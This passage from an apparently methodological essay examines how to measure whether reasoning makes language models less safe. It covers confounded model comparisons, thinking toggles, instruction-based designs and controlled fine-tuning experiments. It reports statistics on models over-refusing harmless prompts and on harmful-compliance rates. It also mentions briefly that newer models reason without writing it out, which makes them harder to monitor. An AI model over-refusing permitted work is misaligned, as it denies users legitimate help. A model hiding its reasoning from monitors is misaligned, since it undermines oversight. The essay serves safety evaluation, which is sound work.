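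Much of the gap in several families comes from refusals of harmless prompts. o4-mini refused 96% of the harmful prompts and GPT-4.1 Mini 90%, so o4-mini would be the safer model by that measure alone, but GPT-4.1 Mini refused only 7% of the harmless ones. Qwen3 Thinking refused 46% of harmless prompts and Instruct 31%. *Refuse without Refusal* showed, through experiments on the wording of safety examples, that developers can adjust this caution through refusal training without changing reasoning. For the OpenAI and Gemini pairs, nobody outside the companies can tell whether the extra caution is a confounder or a mediator.

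The study sent all requests through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. This controls for anything OpenRouter itself adds. The researchers say it controls for safety filters at the provider, but it may not, because OpenRouter passes requests to the companies that run the models, and those companies may use different filters or precision for different models. The published model list also gives names such as "DeepSeek R1" without specifying the checkpoint.

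### Is the Qwen3 pair one model with a toggle?

The missing identifiers matter most for Qwen3. The study describes Qwen3 235B Thinking and Instruct as sharing a base model "with a thinking toggle", and calls this its strongest controlled comparison. If the two were the same weights run in two settings, the difference of −0.22 would come from how the model was run, and differences in weights could not confound it.

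In April 2025 Alibaba released Qwen3-235B-A22B, which could switch between thinking and answering directly. In July, Qwen announced in its documentation that "Instruct-only and Thinking-only models are coming back", in a series numbered 2507. Qwen states on the model cards that Instruct-2507 supports only the non-thinking mode and Thinking-2507 supports only the thinking mode.

The names in the study, "Thinking" and "Instruct", match the two July checkpoints, whereas the April model had a single name for both modes. The researchers also report that Qwen3 Thinking kept reasoning when asked to answer directly, and they explain that the programming interface could selectively switch off reasoning in o4-mini but not in the other reasoning models. The April model had a switch to turn off reasoning, so this also suggests that they used the July models. Without identifiers we can't be certain, but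 the pair is very probably the two July checkpoints.

Alibaba announced that it would abandon Qwen3's hybrid mode and train instruct and thinking models separately to get the best quality from each, according to ActuIA's *Alibaba launches Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 and breaks away from hybrid reasoning*. Lin, a former member of the Qwen team, explains why in *From 'Reasoning' Thinking to 'Agentic' Thinking*. Customers wanted the instruct model to be brief and cheap and to follow formatting instructions, whereas a good thinking model uses more tokens on hard problems and explores alternatives. The two needed substantially different data, and poorly curated mixtures made both modes worse.

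The July checkpoints also differed a lot from the April model. With thinking off, the April model scored 24.7% on a 2025 mathematics competition, and Instruct-2507 scored 70.3%. With thinking on, the April model scored 81.5% and the July model 92.3%. A chat model that scores 70% on such a test has probably had a good deal of reasoning training, so this pair may have the same problem as R1 and V3.

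The difference of −0.22 is between two releases with the same architecture and probably the same pretraining, but different post-training, so it is not an effect of use. Alibaba may have trained Thinking-2507 to refuse more readily, or the model's reasoning may lead it to treat harmless requests as dangerous. The study found that Thinking often reasoned at length before making a mistake. This fits the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first, because a model trained to be cautious would also reason cautiously.

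### Distillation and the size of the student

R1 was the only reasoning model in the study with a clear advantage. To find out where the advantage came from, the researchers compared R1 with R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a Qwen model trained on R1's answers by supervised fine-tuning. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that DeepSeek trained these distilled Qwen models on about 800,000 examples, without reinforcement learning.

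| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 85% | 8% | 0.77 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 65% | 8% | 0.57 |
| V3 | 78% | 23% | 0.55 |

The student wrote longer reasoning traces than its teacher but refused far fewer harmful prompts. The study's abstract concludes from this that R1's advantage "requires GRPO reinforcement learning". GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, has a model write several answers to one prompt, scores them, and makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely.

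The two models also differ in size. R1 has 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for each token, and the student has 32 billion. The researchers acknowledge this but point out that V3 is as large as R1 and scored no better than the student. Size alone therefore does not guarantee good calibration, though we still don't know how a student as large as R1 would have scored. The student was also built on a different base model, from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, and did not go through R1's last training stage, which included safety rewards.

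Another reason to doubt that GRPO is the explanation is that DeepSeek also used it on V3. *When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* offers a better hypothesis in its discussion, that R1's last training stage rewarded harmlessness across the whole response, including the reasoning trace. This is plausible, but it would make refusal training a large part of the explanation for the +0.17, and a developer could also reward a chat model for harmless answers. To separate these causes, someone could give the 32-billion-parameter student a final stage like R1's and test it before and after, which would hold its size and parent fixed.

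### When the baseline is not the parent

Model names can also mislead readers about which model another was trained from. Kini and colleagues compared reasoning models with what they call matched instruction-tuned baselines on safety, toxicity, stereotyping, ethics, privacy and robustness. They present each reasoning model as a conversion of its baseline, but the baseline they use for both DeepScaleR-1.5B and R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B is Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and neither model was trained from it.

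DeepSeek built R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a base model for mathematics. The developers of DeepScaleR then started from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and added reinforcement learning. DeepCoder-1.5B, a programming model that Kini and colleagues used as a check, has the same parent as DeepScaleR. The toxicity scores, which an automatic classifier assigned to the models' continuations of 1,200 prompts, look quite different once the table shows the true parents:

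| Model | True parent | Neutral instructions | Instructions to be toxic | Instructions not to be toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11.93 | 27.50 | 10.49 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 23.29 | 36.42 | 17.95 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 23.59 | 36.23 | 18.52 |
| DeepCoder-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 23.85 | 35.99 | 18.01 |

DeepScaleR's toxicity under neutral instructions is 11.66 points higher than the instruct model's, and Kini and colleagues attribute the difference to reinforcement learning. But the reinforcement learning started from a different model, DeepScaleR's true parent, and toxicity is only 0.30 points higher than in that model, so almost all of the increase was there before the reinforcement learning began. Under instructions to be toxic, DeepScaleR is slightly less toxic than its parent.

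The study uses DeepCoder to argue that reinforcement learning itself raises toxicity, whether the training problems are mathematics or code. But DeepCoder and DeepScaleR share a parent model, and its score of 23.29 is a simpler explanation for their similarity. The same error affects the study's comparison of training methods, which counts DeepScaleR as evidence about reinforcement learning and its parent as evidence about distillation.

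R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B still scores far above the instruct model. But its parent was a base model that had never learned a chat model's refusals. Cho and colleagues found that the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B was already unsafe before any reasoning training. The distilled models' weak safety could therefore come from their parent models, a confounder, rather than from reasoning. This matters for the study's most striking safety result, a fall in the safety score from 80% to 20%, because that result compares instruct models with distilled ones.

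The direction of the difference varies even within the distilled group. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was less toxic than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, at 15.72 against 32.59. But DeepSeek built the distilled model from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so this apparent improvement is no better evidence about reasoning than the deterioration at 1.5B.

Kini and colleagues also compared the April version of Qwen3-4B, with thinking on, to a non-thinking baseline from July, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. Switching thinking off in the April model would have given them a baseline with the same weights. They tested the July thinking model against the July baseline too, so their results show how much the choice of checkpoint matters. When told to be toxic, the April thinking model scored 69.64, the July thinking model 28.95 and the baseline 20.27. The two thinking models are about 41 points apart, while the July thinking model is less than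 nine points above the baseline.

The study's comparisons with the s1.1 models are probably sounder. The 32-billion-parameter version of s1.1 was fine-tuned from an instruct model, and if the smaller versions were too, the study compared each s1.1 model with the model it was fine-tuned from. Average toxicity under neutral instructions rose from 17.72 for the instruct models to 41.93 for the s1.1 models. Fine-tuning on written-out reasoning does seem to have raised toxicity with the s1.1 recipe, although the comparison doesn't control for the effect of fine-tuning in general.

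### What a released pair can show

All of these pairs support claims about how two releases differ. Someone choosing between o4-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini learns that GPT-4.1 Mini separated harmful from harmless prompts much better in this test, and doesn't need to know why. Each claim should name the checkpoints, prompts, settings and host, because changing any of them can change the result.

The 18-model study repeated the comparison with 25 harmful prompts and 25 harmless messages from real ChatGPT users. Both OpenAI models then scored a perfect 1.00, and o4-mini's over-refusal rate fell from 49% to zero. Qwen3 Thinking went from 0.22 below Instruct to 0.04 above it. A test with so few prompts could easily miss moderate differences, but the change for o4-mini is too large to be luck. A company whose users send ordinary messages would learn little from the original gap of 0.36. Sampling settings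 also matter. When the study made the models' choice of words more random, R1's over-refusal rate doubled from 14% to 28%.

Released pairs can also refute sweeping claims. o3-mini was safer than both chat models on all six of Zhou and colleagues' tests, which disproves the claim that every reasoning model is less safe than every chat model. But the mixed results across the five families do not establish that reasoning makes some models safer and others less safe. Reasoning could have the same small effect in every family, with refusal training causing the rest of the variation.

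## Switching reasoning on and off in one model

Some reasoning models have a thinking toggle, a setting that makes the same weights answer with or without a written reasoning trace. An evaluator who tests one checkpoint in both settings doesn't need to reconstruct its lineage. Pretraining, refusal training, parent model and size are the same in both settings, so none of them can confound the comparison, even if the developer has never published anything about them.

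This design estimates Y(1,1) − Y(1,0), the effect of using reasoning in a model that has already learned to reason. For the invented model B, that was 8 − 13, or −5 percentage points. The design can't estimate the effect of training the model to reason, because the model has had that training in both settings.

The evaluator still has to use the same system prompt, numerical precision and filters on both sides.

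The two modes can also differ in their training data, even though they share the same weights. According to *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), developers typically create the toggle by adding a control marker to the prompt and fine-tuning the model on both reasoned and direct answers. If the direct answers happened to include more refusals, the model would learn to refuse more often with thinking off. The toggle would then change the unsafe rate for a reason that has little to do with reasoning. A researcher making a claim about reasoning has to account for this, but a customer who only wants to know what the switch does can ignore it.

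### Ways to switch

Evaluators have several ways to reduce or remove the trace, and not every model supports all of them:

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Template flag | The software that formats the conversation adds a marker that the developer trained the model to respond to | Only some models have one, and the model may have learned different refusal habits for each setting |
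| Empty reasoning block | The evaluator starts the response with a reasoning section that is already closed, so that the answer comes next | The model may never have met an empty block in training |
| Instruction | The prompt asks the model to answer directly | The model may ignore it, and the wording may itself affect refusals |
| Token budget | The software ends the trace after a set number of tokens and makes the model answer | Unless the budget is zero, the model still reasons |
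| Effort level | A setting such as "low" or "high" changes how long the model tends to reason | Low effort is not the same as off |

The methods can overlap. Switching thinking off in Qwen3-8B, for example, makes the response begin with an empty reasoning block. A trained flag is usually the best choice because the developer has trained the model for both settings. Forcing an empty block on a model that always reasoned in training gives it an unfamiliar input, and its refusals might change for that reason alone. Budgets and effort levels help answer the narrower question of whether more reasoning makes a model safer than less.

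### The Qwen3 experiment

In November 2026, Latif and colleagues used the toggle to test four sizes of Qwen3. Within each size they kept the checkpoint, precision and generation budget the same and changed only the thinking setting. Each model received 1,636 harmful requests, 1,200 from a test set called AILuminate and 436 from SORRY-Bench, and gave one response to each. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the final answers:

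| Model size | Unsafe rate, thinking off | Unsafe rate, thinking on | Difference | Difference on requests answered in both settings (95% interval) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 47.1% | 52.8% | +5.7 | +6.2 (3.9 to 8.4) | < 0.001 |
| 1.7B | 31.7% | 40.8% | +9.1 | +9.2 (7.1 to 11.4) | < 0.001 |
| 4B | 16.4% | 18.9% | +2.5 | +3.2 (1.5 to 4.9) | < 0.001 |
| 8B | 18.3% | 20.0% | +1.7 | +1.7 (0.1 to 3.4) | 0.0535 |

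Thinking raised the unsafe rate at every size, though the evidence at 8B is weaker. The p-values come from McNemar's test, which suits designs where the same requests are used in both settings. The test counts only the requests whose verdict changed between settings. If thinking made no difference, about half of the changes should go each way. At 8B, the published figures imply that roughly 112 requests got an unsafe answer only with thinking on and 84 only with thinking off. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in twenty.

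With thinking on, the models failed to produce a usable answer for at most 2% of requests, but those requests were atypical. This happened on 29 requests for the 0.6B model, and the published counts imply that it had answered 21 of them unsafely with thinking off. The simple difference counts these requests only with thinking off, so it slightly understates the increase in unsafe answers. Restricting the comparison to requests answered in both settings corrects this.

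The unsafe rate also rose at every size under two other automated judges, but by different amounts. At 8B, the rate on SORRY-Bench under its own judge rose from 37.1% with thinking off to 58.6% with thinking on. The rate on AILuminate under Llama Guard 2 rose from 3.6% to 9.1%. Some of the large jump on SORRY-Bench may come from the reasoning traces, since Latif and colleagues gave its judge the raw response in at least some of their tests.

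When a response counted as unsafe if either its trace or its answer contained harmful material, thinking raised the unsafe rate by 5.2 to 13.4 points. But only the thinking setting produces a trace, so its responses can fail in two places. Comparing only the final answers is fairer unless users can read the trace.

The increases are smaller in the two larger models, but the researchers ran those models at 4-bit precision and the two smaller ones at 16-bit. This difference doesn't confound the effect within any one size, but it confounds comparisons across sizes, so the results don't establish that the problem fades with size.

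Latif and colleagues also describe their paper as an evaluation of the loss of safety "resulting from reasoning post-training". As they acknowledge in their appendix, the Qwen3 experiment can't support that description, because each model had the same post-training in both settings. It supports only the narrower conclusion that these four models gave harmful help somewhat more often when they reasoned first.

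### Checking that the switch worked

A manipulation check is a test that the feature was present on one side of the comparison and absent on the other. For a thinking toggle, it is tempting to check only that the reasoning block is empty. Wang and colleagues showed why this isn't enough. They gave Qwen3-8B two mathematics tests and a science test, with thinking on and off, and used an older chat model without a toggle for comparison. Besides the average length of the responses, they counted words that often accompany reasoning, such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively":

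| Test | Measure | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B, thinking off | Qwen3-8B, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Tokens per response | 703 | 958 | 4,384 |
| | Reflection words | 0 | 646 | 83,703 |
| AIME24 | Tokens per response | 1,729 | 4,062 | 11,395 |
| | Reflection words | 0 | 184 | 12,184 |
| GPQA | Tokens per response | 775 | 1,365 | 7,451 |
| | Reflection words | 0 | 616 | 66,152 |

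Turning thinking off removed about 99% of the reflection words, but Qwen3-8B still sometimes reasoned in the answer itself, after the empty thinking block. In one solution to a competition problem, it worked through numbered steps, wrote that a result was not correct and tried again.

The longer responses are weaker evidence of leakage than the reflection words, because Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 are different releases whose response lengths may differ for many reasons. Wang and colleagues therefore also trained three versions of the same base model, one on reasoned answers, one on direct answers and one on a mixture of both. With thinking off, the mixed version wrote substantially longer answers than the version trained only on direct ones, so the reasoning examples had affected that setting too.

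How much a model still reasons with thinking off depends on how it was trained. In another of their experiments, a model trained on 20,000 mixed examples averaged 2,214 tokens per response on MATH500 with thinking off. The average fell to 776 with 140,000 examples, and to 586 when they taught the model to reason first and then introduced direct answers. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a toggle that works cleanly in one model will work cleanly in another.

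Leakage usually moves the measured effect towards zero. If model B still reasoned in a fifth of its "off" responses, its unsafe rate with thinking off would be 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12%, and the measured effect would be −4 points instead of −5. The −4 is the right number for a customer deciding whether to use the switch, because the customer will get the same leaky setting, but it underestimates the effect of reasoning itself.

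The evaluator should check for leakage on the safety prompts themselves, because harmful requests may need far less working out than mathematics problems, and leakage may differ between the two. For each setting, the evaluator should report how many responses had a trace, how long the traces were, and how often reflection words appeared in the answers. A mathematics test is still useful as a second check. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME24 fell from 63% to 24% with thinking off, which confirms that the switch removed much of the model's useful reasoning.

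### When the model ignores the instruction

Many reasoning models have no toggle, so an evaluator may simply ask them not to reason. *When does chain-of-thought improve safety?*, the study of 18 models, tried this with seven reasoning models. A system prompt told them to "answer directly without step-by-step reasoning", and the researchers compared each model's calibration (its refusal rate on harmful prompts minus its refusal rate on harmless ones) with and without this instruction:

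| Model | Without instruction | With instruction | Change | Stopped reasoning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.45 | 0.22 | −0.23 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.54 | 0.52 | −0.02 | Yes |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.77 | 0.55 | −0.22 | No |
| QwQ 32B | 0.69 | 0.67 | −0.02 | No |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 0.48 | 0.31 | −0.17 | No |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.53 | 0.22 | −0.31 | No |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.54 | 0.26 | −0.28 | No |

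Only two of the seven models followed the instruction. The researchers suggest that o4-mini depends on reasoning to make good safety decisions, while Gemini's safe behavior is already encoded in its weights. They call these findings preliminary.

Drug trials have a similar problem when some patients don't take their pills. Researchers can still learn about the drug's effect by treating the assignment as an instrument, which is something that affects who gets the treatment but doesn't otherwise affect the outcome. Here the instruction is the instrument and reasoning is the treatment.

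Write R₁ for the unsafe rate with the instruction and R₀ for the rate without it. Write S₁ and S₀ for the share of responses in which the model reasons, with and without the instruction. The intention-to-treat effect is the effect of giving the instruction, whether or not the model obeys:

intention-to-treat effect = R₁ − R₀

This is all that an operator needs to know when deciding whether to add the instruction to a product. To estimate the effect of reasoning itself, the researcher divides by the change in how often the model reasons. Statisticians call the result the Wald ratio:

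Wald ratio = (R₁ − R₀) / (S₁ − S₀)

Suppose that model B has no toggle. Without the instruction it always reasons, and its unsafe rate is 8%. With the instruction it still reasons in 60% of its responses and answers directly in the other 40%. If reasoning has the same effect on every request, the unsafe rate with the instruction will be 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 13 = 10%. The intention-to-treat effect is +2 points, and the Wald ratio is

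(10 − 8) / (0.6 − 1) = 2 / (−0.4) = −5

This is the correct effect of use. If the effect varied between requests, the ratio would be the average effect only for requests where the instruction stopped B from reasoning. Those might be mostly simple requests, and the effect on harder ones could differ.

The calculation fails if the instruction changes refusals other than by stopping the reasoning. B might interpret "answer directly" as a demand for compliance, which could raise its unsafe rate by three points even when it goes on reasoning. The rate with the instruction would then be 13%, and the Wald ratio would be 5 / (−0.4) = −12.5, two and a half times the true effect. If the instruction instead made B more cautious and lowered the rate by three points, the ratio would be (−1) / (−0.4) = +2.5, and reasoning would appear harmful. The error grows as the model obeys the instruction less often.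 If B obeyed only 10% of the time, the same three-point increase would give a ratio of −35.

The 18-model study suggests that the instruction also changed refusals in some other way. If it worked only by stopping reasoning, it should have had no effect on the five models that kept reasoning. Yet four of the five lost between 0.17 and 0.31, and the average change across all five was −0.20. The average change for the two models that obeyed was smaller, at −0.125.

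R1 fell by 0.22 and kept reasoning, so it is hard to attribute o4-mini's fall of 0.23 to the loss of reasoning. Gemini's small change doesn't show that its reasoning was unimportant, because the effects of the instruction and of the loss of reasoning could have canceled out. Some of the changes may be due to chance, since each score comes from a single run and, by the study's estimate, the smallest difference it can reliably detect is about 0.14. The instruction may also have shortened some traces without removing them, in which case part of the fall would still be an effect of reasoning.

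A researcher can test for this problem on a model that does have a toggle by switching thinking off and adding the instruction to half of the runs. With little reasoning left to suppress, the difference between the two halves would show the effect of the wording itself. For a model without a toggle, the researcher could add a control instruction that has a similar tone but doesn't mention reasoning, such as a request to use plain language. Neither test is perfect, since models may react differently to the same words, but a large change in either would be a clear warning against using the Wald ratio.

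### Does the trace affect the decision?

A toggle might change the unsafe rate because the model has learned to be more compliant in one setting, rather than because of the written trace. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) examined how much the trace contributes to the decision to refuse. They tested Qwen3-8B, the 7B version of Olmo 3 Think, Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B.

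They first trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal. The probe used only the model's internal state at the first token of the trace, before any visible reasoning. Given one request the model went on to refuse and one it answered, the probe ranked them correctly 84% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A similar classifier that used only the text of the first token did little better than guessing.

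This shows that the outcome is predictable early, but not that the trace has no effect. Some requests are so obviously harmful that any sensible reasoning would end in a refusal. The probe could predict those refusals even if the reasoning caused them.

A second experiment tested the trace more directly. For each prompt, the researchers sampled eight traces, cut each one off at several points, and generated eight final answers from each shortened trace. They scored the disagreement among the eight answers as 4q(1 − q), where q is the share that refused. The score is 0 if all the answers agree and 1 if they split evenly. If each answer were decided by a coin flip, the average score would be 0.875. After only 20% of the trace, the average was below 0.2 for every model. A refusal rate of 95% gives a score of 0.19.

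So the last four-fifths of the trace rarely changed the decision, even though the model could still appear to be weighing it up. Between 15% and 34% of traces switched at least once between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance, but most of these switches (71% to 92%) had no statistically significant effect on the final answer.

The first fifth of the trace could still affect the outcome. Ri and colleagues also tested a defense called SafePath, which starts the trace with a short safety reminder. It lowered Olmo 3 Think's unsafe rate from 70.6% to 30.7% but raised its over-refusal rate from 21.2% to 49.1%. An opening written by someone else can therefore change the outcome, but the model's own opening may have less influence because it comes from the same internal state that already predicts the decision.

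If the decision is mostly settled by the end of the first fifth of the trace, cutting a trace from 5,000 tokens to 1,000 will hardly change the unsafe rate, and the evaluator could wrongly conclude that reasoning has no effect. A comparison of token budgets should therefore include a budget of zero.

Ri and colleagues made this comparison too, with 32 responses per prompt in each setting. The majority decision stayed the same for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and on whether the prompts were harmful. Thinking therefore changed the majority decision on up to 30% of prompts, so the net effect can be small even when many decisions change in both directions. In Latif and colleagues' results for Qwen3-8B, the verdict changed on about 12% of requests, but the unsafe rate rose by only 1.7 points. Some of those changes were probably due to chance, since the experiment used one response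 per request in each setting.

None of the four models improved on both its unsafe rate and its over-refusal rate with thinking on. Qwen3-8B, Olmo 3 Think and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to comply more, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more. This suggests that in the Qwen3 experiment, which used only harmful requests, thinking may have made Qwen3 more willing to answer in general, rather than worse at recognizing harm. To tell these apart, an evaluator also needs to test harmless requests with thinking on and off.

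A model may also keep reasoning when its trace is switched off. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that recent models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. For these models, switching the trace on and off measures the effect of writing the reasoning down. A high score on difficult mathematics with thinking off would be a sign of unwritten reasoning, which counting reflection words would not detect.

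## Training a pair that differs in one thing

Turning a model's thinking on and off can measure the effect of using that feature, but not the effect of training the model to have it. To measure the effect of training, a researcher has to train two copies of the same parent model, with the feature as the only difference in their training. This costs much more than testing released models, but the researcher knows the full lineage of both models.

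### A recipe for reasoning

For reasoning, the researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Choose one parent, normally a chat model that already refuses harmful requests.
2. Collect one set of harmless prompts, such as mathematics problems and general questions.
3. Have one teacher model answer every prompt twice, once with a reasoning trace and once directly.
4. Add the same refusal examples to both sets of answers.
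5. Fine-tune one copy of the parent on the reasoned answers and another on the direct answers.
6. Repeat both runs with several training seeds, so that nobody mistakes a chance difference between two runs for an effect.
7. Test all the models on the same harmful and harmless requests.

Boizard and colleagues used most of this recipe to study capability. Their teacher, the April version of Qwen3-235B-A22B, answered 1.3 million general prompts and 300,000 mathematics prompts with thinking on and off. They trained Qwen2.5 models of five sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on each kind of answer and tested them on 18 benchmarks. They released the paired data, so a safety researcher could reuse it.

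Using one teacher avoids a problem in *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), which compared students of a reasoning teacher with students of a different, non-reasoning teacher of the same size. The reasoning teacher's students wrote better summaries, but the researchers attribute this to the teacher as a whole, because the two teachers differed in more than reasoning.

Even with one teacher, the two sets of answers can differ in quality. The April Qwen3 model, for example, was far better at mathematics with thinking on, so a student trained on its direct answers gets data with more mistakes as well as no thinking traces. The researcher can reduce this difference by keeping only the prompts where both answers reach the same correct result.

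A safety study also needs a different starting model. Boizard and colleagues started from base models, which have had no refusal training and so have few refusals to lose. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) recommends instruction-tuned models as baselines, so that the effects of learning to chat aren't confused with those of learning to reason. This is good advice for choosing a parent model, although some of the paper's own baselines weren't the parents of the models it compared them with.

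The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, can also differ between the two models. Boizard and colleagues picked the best rate for each kind of answer separately, and the rate for reasoned answers was 1.4 to 3 times higher at every model size. Separate rates are fair when comparing accuracy, because each model should perform at its best. In a safety study, the higher rate might itself erode refusals, so the researcher should use one rate for both models or train each model at both rates.

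The refusal examples have to match closely because even a few can greatly change how safe a model is. *Self-Jailbreaking* added 50 examples of reasoning about safety to the training data of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, which then refused more than 95% of harmful requests. If the teacher happened to refuse a few dozen prompts in one mode and answer them in the other, that difference could affect safety more than reasoning does. The researcher should remove every prompt that the teacher refused in either mode before adding the shared refusal examples.

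The recipe measures the effects of training and use together, but Boizard and colleagues also trained students on a shuffled mix of reasoned and direct examples, which gets closer to the effect of training alone. Students trained on 25% to 50% reasoned examples still gave short answers but did better at mathematics than students trained on none. Comparing the unsafe rates of these two groups would roughly estimate Y(1,0) − Y(0,0), the effect of training when the feature is off. With more than 50% reasoned examples, students began to reason by default.

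### The harmless fine-tuning control

Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data, with no reasoning involved, can weaken its refusals. Many studies, like that of Cho and colleagues, compare a reasoning model only with the parent model it was trained from, so they can't separate this effect from that of reasoning. To do that, the researcher needs a third model, trained from the same parent for just as long on data without reasoning.

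Suppose a parent has an unsafe rate of 5%. After fine-tuning on direct answers its rate is 14%, and after fine-tuning on reasoned answers to the same prompts it is 26%. The increase over the parent splits into two parts:

26 − 5 = (26 − 14) + (14 − 5)

21 = 12 + 9

Reasoning accounts for 12 points and fine-tuning in general for 9. Without the control, the researcher would report 21.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, reported a very large increase without such a control. They downloaded three reasoning models and compared them with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 harmful requests. An automated moderation model judged the answers, and the harmful score is the percentage it marked as harmful. GPQA is a test of graduate-level science:

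| Model | Harmful score | GPQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 16.7% | 40.4% |
| LIMO-32B | 29.5% | 49.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 50.7% | 55.6% |
| s1.1-32B | 60.4% | 58.6% |

Huang and colleagues suggest that harm rises in proportion to reasoning ability. The three reasoning models do rank in the same order in both columns, but that would happen by chance one time in six. Huang and colleagues also say that all three were built from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, whereas DeepSeek built its distilled model from the base version.

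LIMO and s1.1 share the same parent model, and their developers used similar numbers of reasoning examples, 817 for LIMO and about 1,000 for s1.1. Yet LIMO's harmful score rose by 12.8 points and s1.1's by 43.7. The number of examples can't explain this gap, so some other difference between the two training recipes must matter a great deal.

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, did include a control. They fine-tuned eight models on GSM8K, a set of more than 7,400 school mathematics problems with worked solutions. For the control, they kept the story in each problem but replaced the question with one that the model could answer by copying. Instead of working out how many clips Natalia sold, for example, it only had to say what she sold. They then measured the change in each model's unsafe rate on 300 harmful requests:

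| Model | Change after mathematics | Change after copying | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +8.70 | −2.18 | +10.88 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | +5.75 | −0.55 | +6.30 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 0.00 | −5.32 | +5.32 |
| OLMo 2 1B | +0.29 | −4.77 | +5.06 |
| Mistral-7B | +11.28 | +7.16 | +4.12 |
| OLMoE | −0.42 | −4.39 | +3.97 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | −0.05 | −3.66 | +3.61 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | +16.64 | +13.31 | +3.33 |
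| Average | +5.27 | −0.05 | +5.32 |

Copying made Mistral-7B and Mixtral much less safe. Someone who compared these two models with their parents would attribute the harm to reasoning, but copying accounts for most of it. Yan and colleagues emphasize the averages and call the effect of copying negligible, but the average of −0.05 combines six decreases with two large increases.

The control also strengthens the main finding. Compared with their parents, four of the eight models barely changed after the mathematics training. Compared with the copying control, all eight became less safe. No single row is very convincing, since four points is only about 12 responses, but the direction is the same in every row. (Elsewhere the paper gives Mixtral's increase after mathematics as 14.18, which would reduce its difference to 0.9.)

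The copying control is an imperfect match because it removes the mathematics along with the reasoning, and its answers are one short sentence while the worked solutions run to several lines. Training on the same mathematics questions with only the final answers would keep the subject the same, but those answers would be even shorter.

### What to hold equal

"Equally long" training can mean an equal number of examples, tokens or computations, or training until both models reach the same skill. These can't all be equal. Boizard and colleagues' reasoned answers were 5 to 20 times as long as the direct ones. Suppose a researcher has 10,000 prompts, with direct answers of 300 tokens and reasoned answers of 3,000. If both models train on every prompt once, one trains on 3 million tokens of answers and the other on 30 million. To match the tokens, the researcher could give the direct-answer model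 ten times as many prompts, which would make its data more varied. Or the researcher could train it on the same prompts ten times, which might make it memorize them.

Training both models on the same number of tokens doesn't quite match their compute either. A model processes each token together with the earlier ones in the sequence, so part of the compute grows with the square of the sequence's length. Training on thirty million tokens of long traces therefore takes more compute than training on thirty million tokens of short answers.

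| Held equal | What still differs | Question the comparison answers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and examples | The reasoned side has many more tokens | What happens if a developer adds traces to its training data? |
| Tokens | The direct side has more prompts or more passes through them | Does the amount of training text explain the harm? |
| Compute | Tokens, or the size of the models | What is the safest way to spend a fixed budget? |
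| Final skill | The amount or kind of training | Is there harm beyond what comes with greater skill? |

The choice of what to hold equal can reverse a result. With equal model sizes and examples, Boizard and colleagues found that training on answers with reasoning produced the more accurate student model in 28 of 40 comparisons. With equal training compute, training a larger model on direct answers usually worked better. On general multiple-choice questions, for example, a 7B model trained on direct answers did about as well as a 3B model trained on answers with reasoning, using a fifth of the training compute. A safety researcher who matched compute in this way would be comparing models of different sizes, so size would be a confounder.

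Matching the two runs on skill, for example by stopping the reasoned run as soon as it equals the direct run at mathematics, hides part of the effect, just as choosing two models of equal capability does.

For most safety questions, I would not choose only one of these matches.

The best main comparison uses the same prompts and number of examples for both models, since developers are usually deciding whether to include the traces. A second control, trained on direct answers but with as many tokens as the model trained on traces, can show whether more training on direct answers would have done the same damage.

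### Crossing reasoning data with refusal data

The effect of reasoning training may depend on how much refusal training accompanies it. A factorial design can measure this by training a model for every combination of the two. Extending the invented example, the researcher trains four copies of the parent, and two of them also get 1,000 refusal examples:

| Unsafe rate (invented figures) | No refusal examples | 1,000 refusal examples |
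|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 14% | 6% |
| Reasoned answers | 26% | 8% |

Reasoning data raise the unsafe rate by 12 points without refusal examples and by 2 points with them. The main effect of reasoning data is the average of these:

(12 + 2) / 2 = +7

Refusal examples lower the rate by 8 points with direct answers and by 18 with reasoned ones, so their main effect is:

(−8 − 18) / 2 = −13

The interaction is the difference between the two effects of reasoning:

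2 − 12 = −10

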